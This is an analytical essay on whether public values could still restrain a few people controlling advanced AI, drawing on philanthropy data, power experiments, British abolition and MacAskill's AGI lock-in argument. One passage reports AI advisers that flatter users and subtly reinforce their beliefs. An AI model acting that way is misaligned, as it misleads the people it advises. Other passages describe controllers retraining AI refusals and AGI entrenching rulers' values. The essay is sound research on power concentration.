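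A norm of human control would also leave the forest unprotected, because the eleven controllers are human and have machines that do exactly what they want. A rule that people must stay in charge of AI can prevent some disasters, but it doesn't determine which people are in charge or require them to listen to anyone else.

### Who could still react

If the public lost its power to react, the eleven might still have to consider one another. Hadfield and Weingast observe that a rule has to satisfy only the people whose help is needed to enforce it. If only the other ten can punish one of the eleven, they have good reason to agree that no member may seize another's data centres, but no such reason to agree on anything about the forest.

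Leaders sometimes benefit from giving their supporters power over them. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who has won power can refuse to reward the people who helped, and because they can foresee this, few will help. A leader can recruit more supporters by organising them into a court that can depose the leader, which makes the promise of a reward believable. This arrangement protects the supporters, not the public, and a leader with an obedient AI army would have little need for it.

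Norms among powerful people are also hard to maintain. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, notes that elites need a state that can discipline cheats among them but won't turn its power on the rest. The eleven would have the same problem with any AI system they trusted to police their agreement. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, point out that most national constitutions last less than two decades, and argue that a lasting one has to lower the stakes of politics for powerful groups as well as ordinary citizens. Control of the most advanced AI could raise those stakes enormously, which makes it more tempting to break a norm once and win permanently.

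Other states may be a better audience for the public. They can withhold chips, minerals or recognition, and some of them answer to voters. People with no influence over their own country's controllers might therefore gain a little influence through voters abroad. This would last only as long as the foreign state had something the controllers needed. Governments also tend to react faster to threats against themselves than to the loss of another country's forest.

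Even a norm that these audiences enforced might reflect what the public used to value. Rival controllers could keep an old rule, such as one against ruling after an election defeat, because everyone already recognises it and it stops any of them from taking over. They might keep enforcing it even if the public changed its mind, so present opinion would not affect their conduct. If people came to care about forests only after they had lost the means to react, they would find it very hard to establish a new norm.

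### Signs that a norm has become empty

The clearest sign that norms aren't restraining a controller is an open breach that has no consequences for them, especially if they don't bother to deny it. A controller who hides a breach, or argues that it wasn't one, still expects somebody to react. Anthropic explained at some length why it had dropped its promise, which suggests that it still had people to satisfy.

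A norm can also lose its meaning while everyone still endorses its wording. "Human control" might at first mean that a person approves each strike, and later mean only that a person could, in principle, switch the system off. To catch this, an observer has to write down early what the phrase rules out and check later whether it still rules out the same things.

Companies' compliance with an agreed limit is very weak evidence that the limit restrains them if they give up nothing by complying, as when none of their models come near it. The evidence would be much stronger if a company held back a profitable model that had crossed the limit while a rival was close behind.

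Silence after a breach of a norm is hard to interpret. People may not mind, or each may be waiting for somebody else to speak first. An anonymous survey could help distinguish the two, provided people believed it was anonymous and the results were published. If the controllers ran the survey and kept the results secret, they would know how much opposition they faced, but their opponents still wouldn't.

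## Checking whether the controllers' own consciences carry public values

The eleven might leave the forest standing simply because they have come to believe that clearing it is wrong. The other channels weaken as the controllers stop needing people, but conscience doesn't depend on that need, so it could still protect the forest when robots do all the work and guard all the gates.

A controller may act kindly without being influenced by the public. Suppose a controller has a 30% chance of sparing a forest if the public wants it spared, and a 25% chance if the public wants it cleared. The public's view then changes the chance by only 5 percentage points.

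### How the public's values could get in

Controllers have parents, teachers and friends, most of whom belong to the public. Some evidence suggests that teaching can change the values of people on their way to powerful jobs. In *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) studied students at Yale Law School, which assigns first-term teachers at random, so students couldn't choose teachers they already agreed with. In a later experiment, students whose teachers stressed traditional economic ideas cared more about increasing the total money, and less about who got it, than students whose teachers drew on the humanities.

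Upbringing passes on old values better than new ones. If the public came to care about forests only last year, a fifty-year-old controller didn't learn that concern at school and would have to pick it up from friends or be persuaded by argument. But very rich people may spend much of their time with one another, which would make their friends a poor sample of the public.

Public values could also reach the controllers through AI advisers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he expects AI systems to advise heads of state, and to become many people's closest confidant and guide them through ethical dilemmas. He would like these systems to help people reflect on their values without pushing a particular moral theory. If the eleven used the same advisers as everyone else, they might hear the arguments that had changed the public's mind, in private and from a source they trusted.

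But MacAskill also noted that a few people at a handful of companies decide what character these advisers have. In the forest case, those people would work for the eleven, who could ask for an adviser that never mentioned the forest. Flattery is a related danger. MacAskill thinks companies may remove the worst of it while their systems still subtly reinforce what users already believe. Some users do object, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had stopped using Google's Gemini because its flattery troubled him so much.

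If the same AI advised both the controllers and the public, the two could also come to agree without the public having influenced the controllers. If the AI persuaded both to save a forest, the forest would survive, but whoever trained the AI would have had more influence than the public. The public's view would affect the decision only if the AI told the controllers what people thought and why, and the controllers took that into account.

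### Why enormous wealth might make people generous

The most hopeful argument about conscience is that even a little might be enough. Most people want things for themselves and also care at least slightly about others. A person can only eat so many meals and live in so many houses, but there are always more people to help. A rich enough person should therefore run out of worthwhile things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good.

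In a simple version, an extra dollar spent on others is always worth 1 to a controller, however much she has already given. An extra dollar spent on herself is worth K/s, where s is what she already spends on herself each year and K is, say, $50 million. She spends on herself until the two are equal, which happens at $50 million. If her yearly income B is higher than that, the share she gives away is

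1 − K/B

She gives nothing on an income of $40 million, half on $100 million, and 99.9% on $50 billion, although her values haven't changed.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of this argument but point out that selfish wants can also be limitless. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more shrines to themselves than a rival has. Suppose the controller values every dollar spent on monuments to herself at 1.1, slightly more than a dollar spent on other people. After spending about $45 million on ordinary comforts, she would spend all the rest on monuments and none on other people, because neither want ever fades. If she gradually tired of monuments, other people would eventually get most of her money again.

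A limitless desire may also be ideological. A controller who wanted to spread one religion across the galaxy might give away nearly everything and still do nothing the public cared about.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people will follow their own reflective values, and give the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of careful thought, you might conclude that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, and that the money should go elsewhere. Few people would cancel the present because of this prediction. Hearing the reasoning might not persuade them either, since it could be like explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a larger share of resources will probably go to altruistic ends in future, but they don't think the argument shows that most will.

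Sparing the forest doesn't require most of them. If it cost the eleven 0.1% of their income, and they spent 6% on others, they could afford it sixty times over. But they would still have to choose it over other good causes, and someone who cared mainly about curing diseases might clear the trees to power the research.

### What billionaires have given so far

Billionaires are already rich enough to test the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion. With a 5% return after inflation, billionaires could give away $800 billion a year without reducing that wealth, but they give only about $50 billion, or 6% of the return. The wealth figure matches the Forbes list reported by Fortune (2025), which counted 3,028 billionaires. Bernama's *Global billionaire wealth tops US$20 trillion as Forbes list hits record 3,428* (2026) put the total at $20.1 trillion a year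 later. If giving had stayed at $50 billion, it would have fallen to 5% of the return.

Yearly figures can be unfair to people who plan to give later. Someone who invested $10 billion at 5% a year and gave it all away after thirty years would give $43 billion, but appear to give nothing for the first twenty-nine years. It is fairer to look at people who promised to give and have since died.

*The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether signers have kept the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Of the 22 American signers who had died, eight had kept the promise, although some estates were still being settled. One of the eight, Chuck Feeney, had given away his whole $8 billion fortune while alive. So some billionaires do give later, but most of these signers had not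 given half despite their public promise. Only about 13% of American billionaires have signed the pledge.

Among the living Americans who signed in 2010, Collins and colleagues found only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, who had given away half their wealth. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283% richer, or 166% after inflation. That comparison makes the group look less generous than it was, because it leaves out seven signers who stopped being billionaires largely by giving money away. But it also shows how hard it is to give away a fortune growing at roughly 9% a year. Collins and colleagues work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that wants much tighter rules on philanthropy by the rich.

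Signing the Giving Pledge doesn't predict giving very well. George Soros never signed, and Fortune (2026) reports that he has given away 76% of his wealth. Elon Musk signed in 2012. *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week* (Tronco, 2026) reports that Musk's foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, about 0.05% of his estimated net worth in November 2026. More than three-quarters of that money went to another nonprofit he founded, which runs a school in Texas.

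According to The Economist's *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (2026), Musk regards his businesses, including Tesla's electric cars and SpaceX's space exploration, as his great contribution to humanity. If so, the share of his wealth he gives to charity is a poor measure of how much he cares about humanity. But what he does for humanity then depends on his own idea of what it needs, which may differ from the public's.

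### The pledges at Anthropic

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company. Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". When the company sold shares to the public in November, the Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

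Nobody can yet tell whether the founders will keep their pledges. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic, in its filing, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares. Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of those listed under his name, into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he thinks donors who see AI as dangerous and promising may feel more urgency than earlier donors.

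Even if the founders keep the pledge in full, they will give away money but not control. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a company the seven founders own together holds a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A founder can give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how the special share votes, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. Amodei also still votes the shares in his donor-advised funds.

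The eleven could do the same with the forest, giving nearly all their profits to hospitals and still deciding alone to clear the land. Giving money away is some evidence of a conscience, but letting other people overrule them would be better evidence of public influence.

### Do people at the top share the public's values?

The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) describes a later experiment in which Fisman and colleagues compared 208 Yale Law students with a broad sample of Americans aged 40 or under. Each person divided money with an anonymous stranger, and the researchers varied how much it cost to give.

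Suppose a player has $10. If each dollar she gives up brings the stranger $4, giving up $2 leaves them both with $8. If each dollar brings only 25 cents, she has to give up $8 for them to end up equal, with $2 each. Someone who cares mainly about equality therefore gives up more when each dollar brings the stranger less, while someone who cares mainly about efficiency (the total amount of money) gives up a lot when each dollar brings $4 and very little when it brings 25 cents.

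Almost 80% of the Yale students leaned towards efficiency, compared with just under half of the public. They were also more likely to be selfish. Boston University reports that undergraduates at Berkeley, whom the researchers treated as a less elite group, fell in between, leaning towards efficiency by about three to two. Over ten times as many of the Yale students called themselves Democrats as Republicans, so knowing their party would not have revealed the difference. Dividing small sums in a laboratory is very different from running a country or an AI company, but students whose choices showed more concern for equality were more likely to go into nonprofit work later.

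The views of technology founders are more relevant here. In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) surveyed nearly 700 founders whose companies had raised more than $19.6 billion. The founders were typically at least as liberal as ordinary Democrats on redistribution, trade and social issues, but close to Republican donors on government regulation. Stanford computer science students already held many of the same views, while biology students did not, which suggests that the industry attracts people with these values as well as teaching them.

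Founders like these might willingly pay higher taxes to help people who lost their jobs to AI, but strongly oppose a law restricting where they could build. Their consciences would then reflect the public's views on poverty much better than its views on forests. But the surveys are at least eight years old, and some prominent founders have since moved towards the Republican Party.

A newer survey, the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. More than half of each group worried more about too little government regulation than too much. The experts included academics as well as company staff, and Pew mostly asked about their expectations rather than their values. But expectations can affect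 decisions just as much. If the eleven believe that their data centres will soon cure cancer, they may clear the forest even if they value forests as much as the public does.

### What power does to people, and who seeks it

Controllers might start with ordinary values and lose them. In an experiment from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to remember having power over someone, and others to remember someone having power over them. Each then drew a letter E on their forehead. Those who had remembered having power were about three times as likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else. But when the *Many Labs 3* project (2016) repeated the experiment with thousands of people, the difference almost disappeared.

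Asking people to remember having power is a poor substitute for giving them some, as Samuel Bendahan and colleagues did in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could choose options that paid the leader more but left the group as a whole with less. Leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more options to choose from. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from corruption as the game went on. The stakes were small and the power lasted only as long as the experiment, so this is weak evidence about someone who controls advanced AI for decades. But it does suggest that a controller's early conduct may be a poor guide to their later conduct.

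Wealth seems to do less harm. The economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put envelopes of money addressed to someone else through the doors of rich and poor homes in the Netherlands. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (2017) reports that the rich were more likely to pass them on. After allowing for how much the poor needed the money, the economists found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others. This gives the abundance argument some support, since people with similar values behaved better when they had more, although a rich person gives up almost nothing by passing on an envelope.

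Who gets power in the first place may matter more. Suppose one person in a hundred is ruthless, and ruthless people are twenty times as likely as others to end up controlling AI. About one controller in six would then be ruthless, and the chance that at least one of the eleven is ruthless would be 87%, compared with 10% if a lottery had chosen them.

Whether power attracts worse people seems to depend on what it offers them. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to roll dice in private and paid them more for higher scores. Those who appeared to cheat were more likely to want government jobs. In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private work. Control of advanced AI would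 offer enormous wealth as well as power, which makes the Indian result the more worrying comparison. Still, some people may seek that control to keep it away from somebody worse.

### How many controllers have to care

Suppose that each controller independently has a 30% chance of acting on the public's view. This figure is invented. It is much lower than the 95% of the public who oppose clearing the forest, because unusual people may gain control and people don't always act on what they believe.

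If each controller independently has a 30% chance of acting on the public's view, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten will. But if eleven controllers decide by majority vote, the chance that at least six will is only 8%. Adding controllers therefore helps if the public needs only one of them to act on its view. It hurts if the public needs a majority, because each member probably won't act on that view and a larger group's majority is more likely to follow suit. If each had a 60% chance instead, a majority of eleven would act on the public's view 75% of the time. This is the logic of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

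The decision rule therefore matters as much as the number of people, and so does how alike the controllers are. If they went to the same universities, know the same people and ask the same AI for advice, they will often be right or wrong together. The middle column below assumes that a shared influence makes all eleven act the same way half the time, and that they otherwise decide independently.

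| What it takes to save the forest | Controllers decide independently | A shared influence decides half the time | Controllers always act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the eleven | 98% | 64% | 30% |
| At least six | 8% | 19% | 30% |
| All eleven | About 1 in 560,000 | 15% | 30% |

If the eleven controllers always act alike, the public is no better off than with one. Similar backgrounds remove most of the benefit of having many controllers when one sympathetic controller is enough to save the forest. When several are needed, similar backgrounds improve the odds of saving it, but never to more than 30%.

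Anthropic's founders show how similar the members of a real group can be. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that all seven left OpenAI to start the company and that each owns about 1.4% of it. Two of them are brother and sister. Pollard adds that Amodei and Jared Kaplan got to know each other as doctoral students, when they shared a car and talked about which charities could do the most good. People with this much in common may well agree on a moral question, whichever way they decide it. A dissenting founder's influence would depend on how the seven decide to vote their special share.

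Giving every controller a veto would create a 98% chance that somebody stopped the clearing, but it would also protect whatever is already happening. If the eleven already kept hens in cages and the public wanted them to stop, any one of them could block the change. The result would be less extreme if each controller owned one-eleventh of the forest and decided alone what to do with it. About 30% of the trees would survive on average, and the public would have a 98% chance of keeping at least some of them.

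## Combining the checks: a past case and three possible futures

In 1787 campaigners in London founded a committee to abolish the slave trade. Few people in Britain could vote, and British ships carried about half the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. Twenty years later Parliament banned the trade. In 1833 it voted to end slavery in the West Indian colonies after a period of forced "apprenticeship", and in 1838 it ended the apprenticeships early. The case is useful for trying out all the checks together because a small ruling group acted on a moral view that had spread mainly among people outside it.

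Acting on that view was expensive. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease. By comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. Warships, diplomats and courts cost Britain only about 0.05% of its income. Most of the rest was business that British traders gave up, so the estimate depends on how much they would have earned if Britain had kept slavery and the slave trade.

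Accounts differ on how much the campaign achieved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the navy captured some 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but calls the patrols only modestly successful and attributes the big fall in the slave trade to Brazil's ban in 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain with ending about 80% of the trade, because they include the effect of that ban, which followed British attacks on slave ships in Brazilian harbours. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologising the campaign and concludes that liberals should use force sparingly. Parliament's reasons for agreeing to pay for the campaign matter more than the navy's success in judging the public's influence.

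### Petitions and pivotal votes

The first wave of petitions, in 1788, probably carried more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 about 390,000 people signed, equal to almost a fifth of all adult men and more than the number who had elected the House of Commons. The Commons voted for abolition in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the bill. Then Britain went to war with revolutionary France, and the government arrested reformers, opened mail and banned meetings of more than fifty people. Abolition bills kept failing until 1806.

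The rulers' situation changed more that year than public opinion did. The fear of revolution had eased, and a new coalition had taken office. Only about one in twenty members of the Commons belonged to the "Saints", who opposed slavery out of religious conviction. But both main parties wanted to look responsive to a public that mostly couldn't vote. Abolition also threatened the people in power less than demands to widen the vote or give Catholics equal rights did, since its most visible effects would be overseas. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups trade votes for each other's causes. The Saints agreed on little besides slavery and had nothing to trade, so their allies got only the credit for supporting abolition.

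By 1833 the campaigners had votes as well as signatures. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the movement. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the Act by the fear of revolution. The main Dissenting groups made up about 6% of adults, but Dissenters made up about 21% of voters. Kaufmann and Pape report that Dissenters favored the Whigs over the Tories by at least 70 to 30. At 70 to 30, the Whigs would have led by about eight points overall if other voters had split evenly. At least 140 candidates who had pledged to support emancipation won seats in 1832, and the following spring nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions.

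Dissenters were also willing to desert their usual party over slavery. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to end the extra duty on foreign sugar, which would have let in slave-grown sugar. Thirty-three of its own MPs abandoned it, and it fell. A bloc like this, larger than the gap between the parties and willing to switch sides, can have more influence than a much larger public that shares a view but wouldn't change its vote over it.

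### Sugar, revolt and conscience

Thomas Clarkson, one of the campaign's leaders, claimed that some 300,000 families had given up West Indian sugar by the end of 1791. There is little evidence that this hurt the planters' business much. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and their share was rising, though a revolt in Haiti had removed a major rival, which may have hidden some losses. The boycott did give women, who couldn't vote, a way to take part, and in the 1820s they led a second, larger one.

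The duty on foreign sugar did more to keep slave-grown sugar out of Britain than shoppers could by refusing to buy it. From 1835 to 1846 it cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. When Parliament equalised the duties on foreign and colonial sugar in 1846, production in Brazil and Cuba rose dramatically, and so did demand for slaves there. Enough British households were willing to buy the cheaper sugar to support this growth, much as Californians voted against eggs from caged hens and went on buying them.

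Enslaved people could withhold the labor that planters depended on completely, but at terrible risk. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, militias led by planters killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches. The revolt failed, but the reprisals disgusted much of the British public just as the Dissenters were gaining votes. So the rebels influenced Parliament partly through other people's reactions. The apprenticeship system then failed, partly because the apprentices would no longer work under coercion. In March 1838, 215 of 484 members voted to end it, against the wishes of both party leaders. The motion failed, but the government gave in after another round of petitions.

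For decades, conscience had achieved little. By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons who thought about slavery considered it immoral, but no sizeable group tried to end it before the 1780s. A historian of abolition, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes a gap between holding a principle and feeling compelled to act on it. In Kaufmann and Pape's account, fear helped to close that gap. Many Dissenters believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as the start of that punishment. Dissenters also saw the planters as part of the same corrupt establishment that barred them from universities and public office.

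Petitions and votes seem to have had the most influence, and both worked only because rulers depended on other people. Rulers who worried about unrest and their own reputation responded to petitions, and parties that could lose office responded to votes. The boycott and the revolts mostly added supporters and urgency to the campaign. Refusal by insiders played little part, since senior admirals who thought the patrols wasted ships complained but sent the ships anyway. Conscience motivated the campaigners and could influence even rulers who needed nobody, but among the rulers it supplied only about thirty reliable votes in the Commons.

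One case can't establish how often this happens. Kaufmann and Pape built their explanation from British evidence, so they say that evidence can't test how well it applies elsewhere. The losers in this case also had some power. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, against the wishes of most abolitionists, because its wealthy members disliked any precedent against private property. The eleven controllers in the forest case might expect similar compensation from any parliament of landowners.

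### Why the chances can't simply be added up

In the 1790s, fear of revolution held back petitions, reform societies and bills in Parliament all at once. The 1833 vote also owed much to the 1832 Reform Act. Anyone in 1793 who treated these routes as independent chances of success would have been too optimistic.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. It leaves out refusal from inside for now, because AI systems might go on refusing after controllers had stopped needing people. Suppose each of the other five channels has a 20% chance of saving the forest. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one works is about 67%.

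Now suppose that the channels can work only if the eleven still depend on other people, that this has a 25% chance of being true, and that each channel then works 80% of the time. Each channel still has a 20% chance of working (80% of 25%). But the chance that at least one works is now only about 25%, because they all fail if the eleven don't depend on other people, and at least one is almost certain to work if they do.

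Conscience doesn't need dependence, so suppose it has its own separate 20% chance while the other four remain linked. The total rises to about 40%. From there, some improvements help much more than others:

| Change to the example | Chance that at least one channel works |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Each linked channel works 95% of the time when dependence holds, instead of 80% | 40% |
| Conscience has a 30% chance instead of 20% | 47% |
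| Dependence has a 50% chance instead of 25% | 60% |

Better petitions and better-organised strikes barely change the result, because the linked channels already offer plenty of ways to succeed if the controllers stay dependent, and none if they don't. Keeping the controllers dependent helps all four. AI refusals could add another chance, but if the eleven write the rules on what their machines refuse, those refusals are likely to fail in the same cases as the eleven's consciences.

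The example also assumes that one working channel is enough, but abolition seems to have needed several. If saving the forest took two of the five original channels, the chance of success would be 26% with independent channels and 25% with linked ones. If it took three, the chances would be 6% and 24%. Linked channels are therefore less likely to provide the one working channel that some campaigns need, but more likely to provide several at once.

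### The three arrangements

The same six checks give very different results in the three arrangements of power. The verdicts below are judgements about how likely each channel is to carry a view that nearly all the public shares. The last column gives evidence that should change them.

| Channel | Many competing firms under working governments | A handful of firms and governments | One person or tight group | Sign that would change the verdict |
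|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Fairly strong: the state can compel firms, though new laws are slow | Mixed: voters reach only the members that answer to them | Very weak: no government can compel the ruler | Up: a firm changes a system because of a new law. Down: it ignores one and pays nothing |
| Withheld work, taxes and consent | Strong for now: firms and states still need people | Weak: the group can pay off the few workers it needs | Very weak once machines handle repairs and policing | Up: a strike stops output for weeks. Down: output recovers within days |
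| Refusal from inside | Weak: a rival supplier takes the job | Mixed: stronger if a job needs several members' systems | Weak: the ruler can retrain the systems | Up: outsiders can block changes to what AI refuses. Down: nobody outside can inspect it |
| Spending and bargaining | Fair: customers can leave, but many buy against their values | Weak: members can trade mainly with one another | Very weak: the ruler can make or take most things | Up: the public gains voting shares or secure land. Down: firms stop competing for customers |
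| Norms of legitimacy | Fair: courts, rivals and voters can punish a clear breach | Mixed: members defend the rules that protect members | Very weak: nobody can punish a breach | Up: a controller gives up something valuable to keep a rule. Down: an open breach costs nothing |
| Conscience | Weak: a firm that spares the forest may lose the land to a rival | Mixed: it depends on how many members must agree | Uncertain: almost everything depends on one character | Up: controllers let others overrule them. Down: they stop hearing critics |

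Most of the verdicts get worse from left to right because the controllers need fewer people outside the group. In the last column, conscience is therefore nearly the only check, and the chances are close to those in the linked example. The world also may not stay in the arrangement it starts in. 80,000 Hours considers some of the mechanisms that concentrate power fairly likely, including AI replacing workers and early leads in AI development that help the leader pull further ahead.

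Conscience gets a low mark in the first arrangement because competition can defeat good intentions. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition leads the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi cites the rise of agriculture as a huge change that came about this way. If fifty firms each own part of a forest and would all prefer to keep it standing, each may still clear its share for fear of falling behind the others. Assadi argues that a world government, strong coordination between countries or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent such a future in principle, and finds it hard to see how it could be prevented without at least one of them.

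In the forest case, a working government could solve the problem with one law for all fifty firms, so elections score better than conscience in the first arrangement, even though the owners agree with the public. Across borders, the same problem would need a treaty, and a single ruler of the world wouldn't face it. Spreading power therefore gives the public more ways to influence each controller, but it can leave every controller less free to do what the public wants.

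### How an arrangement might become permanent

The British public failed at first to get the slave trade abolished, but it had time to try again. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, British ships carried roughly 400,000 enslaved people in the 1790s, while abolition was stalled in Parliament. The delay was catastrophic for those people, but it didn't prevent abolition later. With advanced AI, the public might not be able to try again after a first failure.

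Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by MacAskill, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work, could make rulers' values last longer than they have in the past. Past rulers died, their successors had different values, and no institution could carry out its founders' wishes exactly. With AGI, a government could write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and give that AGI authority over every armed robot. It could store copies of the AGI in several places to make it hard to destroy, and reload the original from time to time to check whether the working versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

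Rulers might also live indefinitely, or alter their own minds so that no argument could change a favourite belief. They could design the AI systems that made up most of the population, and perhaps human children, to approve of them. Many of the shocks that have destabilised governments might also stop. If scientists had already discovered nearly everything, new inventions would no longer shift power between groups, and a single dominant world power would have no foreign rival to invade it.

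A ruler wouldn't need all this at the start. Someone who was secure for ten years could use the time to become secure for another twenty, and then for forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the ruler has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10%, the chance of lasting ten periods is 35%, and it falls towards zero as the number of periods grows. But ten periods that double in length from ten years would last more than 10,000 years, so even a ruler whose risk never fell could outlast every government in history.

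Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* counts a feature of the world as locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. A ruler's policy can therefore be locked in even if the ruler could change it at any time, as long as they almost certainly never will. A public trying to save a forest would be no better off under such a ruler than under a machine nobody can switch off.

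MacAskill isn't confident that any of this will happen. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a short summary of the essay, he gave a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion (runaway growth in what AI can do) would start within ten years. A reader of the summary offered a simpler argument that doesn't depend on constitutions or immortality. The reader argued that values and institutions change largely because technology, the economy and the population change, so they will change more slowly once those do.

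### Reasons to doubt it

The economist Robin Hanson had already objected to an earlier version of the argument in MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that things can last a very long time without keeping the same values. Cities, firms and nations outlive their members and still change what they care about, and old software needs constant repair. To make its values last, a power would have to keep them stable and defeat everyone else, and Hanson doubts that any one AI project will get a large enough lead to do that.

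Reloading an original AGI partly addresses this by allowing a check that firms lack, since no firm can bring back its founder to check on the present managers. But the check depends on someone wanting it. If the eleven had changed their minds about their own constitution, they would have a strong reason to stop reloading the AGI, and they could do so unless they had already given it enough power to overrule them.

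The philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, criticizes the idea that society is malleable now and will harden later. He objects that MacAskill's book offers no measure of how malleable a society is and pays too little attention to the institutions that keep many values alive. He also notes that one argument for lasting AGI institutions assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set one up, which would require something close to world peace. This is a good objection to a worldwide lock-in by treaty. It is weaker against another possibility in Forethought's essay, in which a single country locks in its own arrangements and later dominates the rest.

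The lack of a measure is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because if nobody can tell how fast a society is hardening, the public can't know how long it has to reach agreement.

### Whether agreement arrives in time

Moral reflection may well take longer than the concentration of power. The slave trade was banned twenty years after the first abolitionist committee formed, and apprenticeship ended thirty-one years after that. The hypothetical company that doubled in size every year went from 1% of the world's output to 99% in fourteen years. AI could speed up the thinking. Forethought suggests that each person might one day run billions of simulations of what they would believe after millions of years of reflection. But people would still have to accept the results and organise around them, and those steps may not get much faster.

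Suppose, for illustration, that power is equally likely to become concentrated at any time in the next twenty years, and that agreement is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next fifty. If the two are independent, agreement has only a 20% chance of coming first. Halving the period for agreement to twenty-five years raises this chance to 40%, as does doubling the period for concentration to forty years. People who want public values to count therefore have a reason to slow the concentration of power even if they cannot speed up agreement.

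Moral agreement would have the most influence if it came before control of AI was concentrated. The eleven would still need permits, staff and customers then, so voters could ban the clearing, buy voting shares or require outside audits of what the machines will refuse. The future controllers would also be more likely to share the view if they grew up among people who already held it.

The danger is that people might entrench a mistake. The US Constitution has preserved some liberal ideas for more than two centuries, but it also made slavery very hard to abolish peacefully. Kaufmann and Pape note that peaceful abolition would have required an amendment supported by three-quarters of the states, which was plainly impossible, and it took a war instead. Even if people could have consulted Madison about slavery after his death, he would have been an awkward judge because he owned slaves.

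MacAskill instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which many moral views can flourish, many futures remain possible, and people make the major decisions by careful reflection. But some institution would have to keep those options open. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition while everyone reflects could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. A weaker body, with a fixed term and several independent governments able to dissolve it, would be less dangerous but also less able to stop someone from racing ahead.

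If agreement comes while power is becoming concentrated, the outcome depends heavily on whether the controllers are still competing. British abolitionists did well when two closely matched parties both wanted public support, but badly during an emergency, when the government treated any reform as a threat. A race between AI powers could have either effect. Rival companies might offer the public concessions in return for land and permission to build, or a government might say that protecting forests would help the enemy. The order of demands also matters. If the public has enough leverage to win only one concession, it might do better to ask for a veto over future clearing than for a promise to spare this year's trees, because the veto would still be useful next year.

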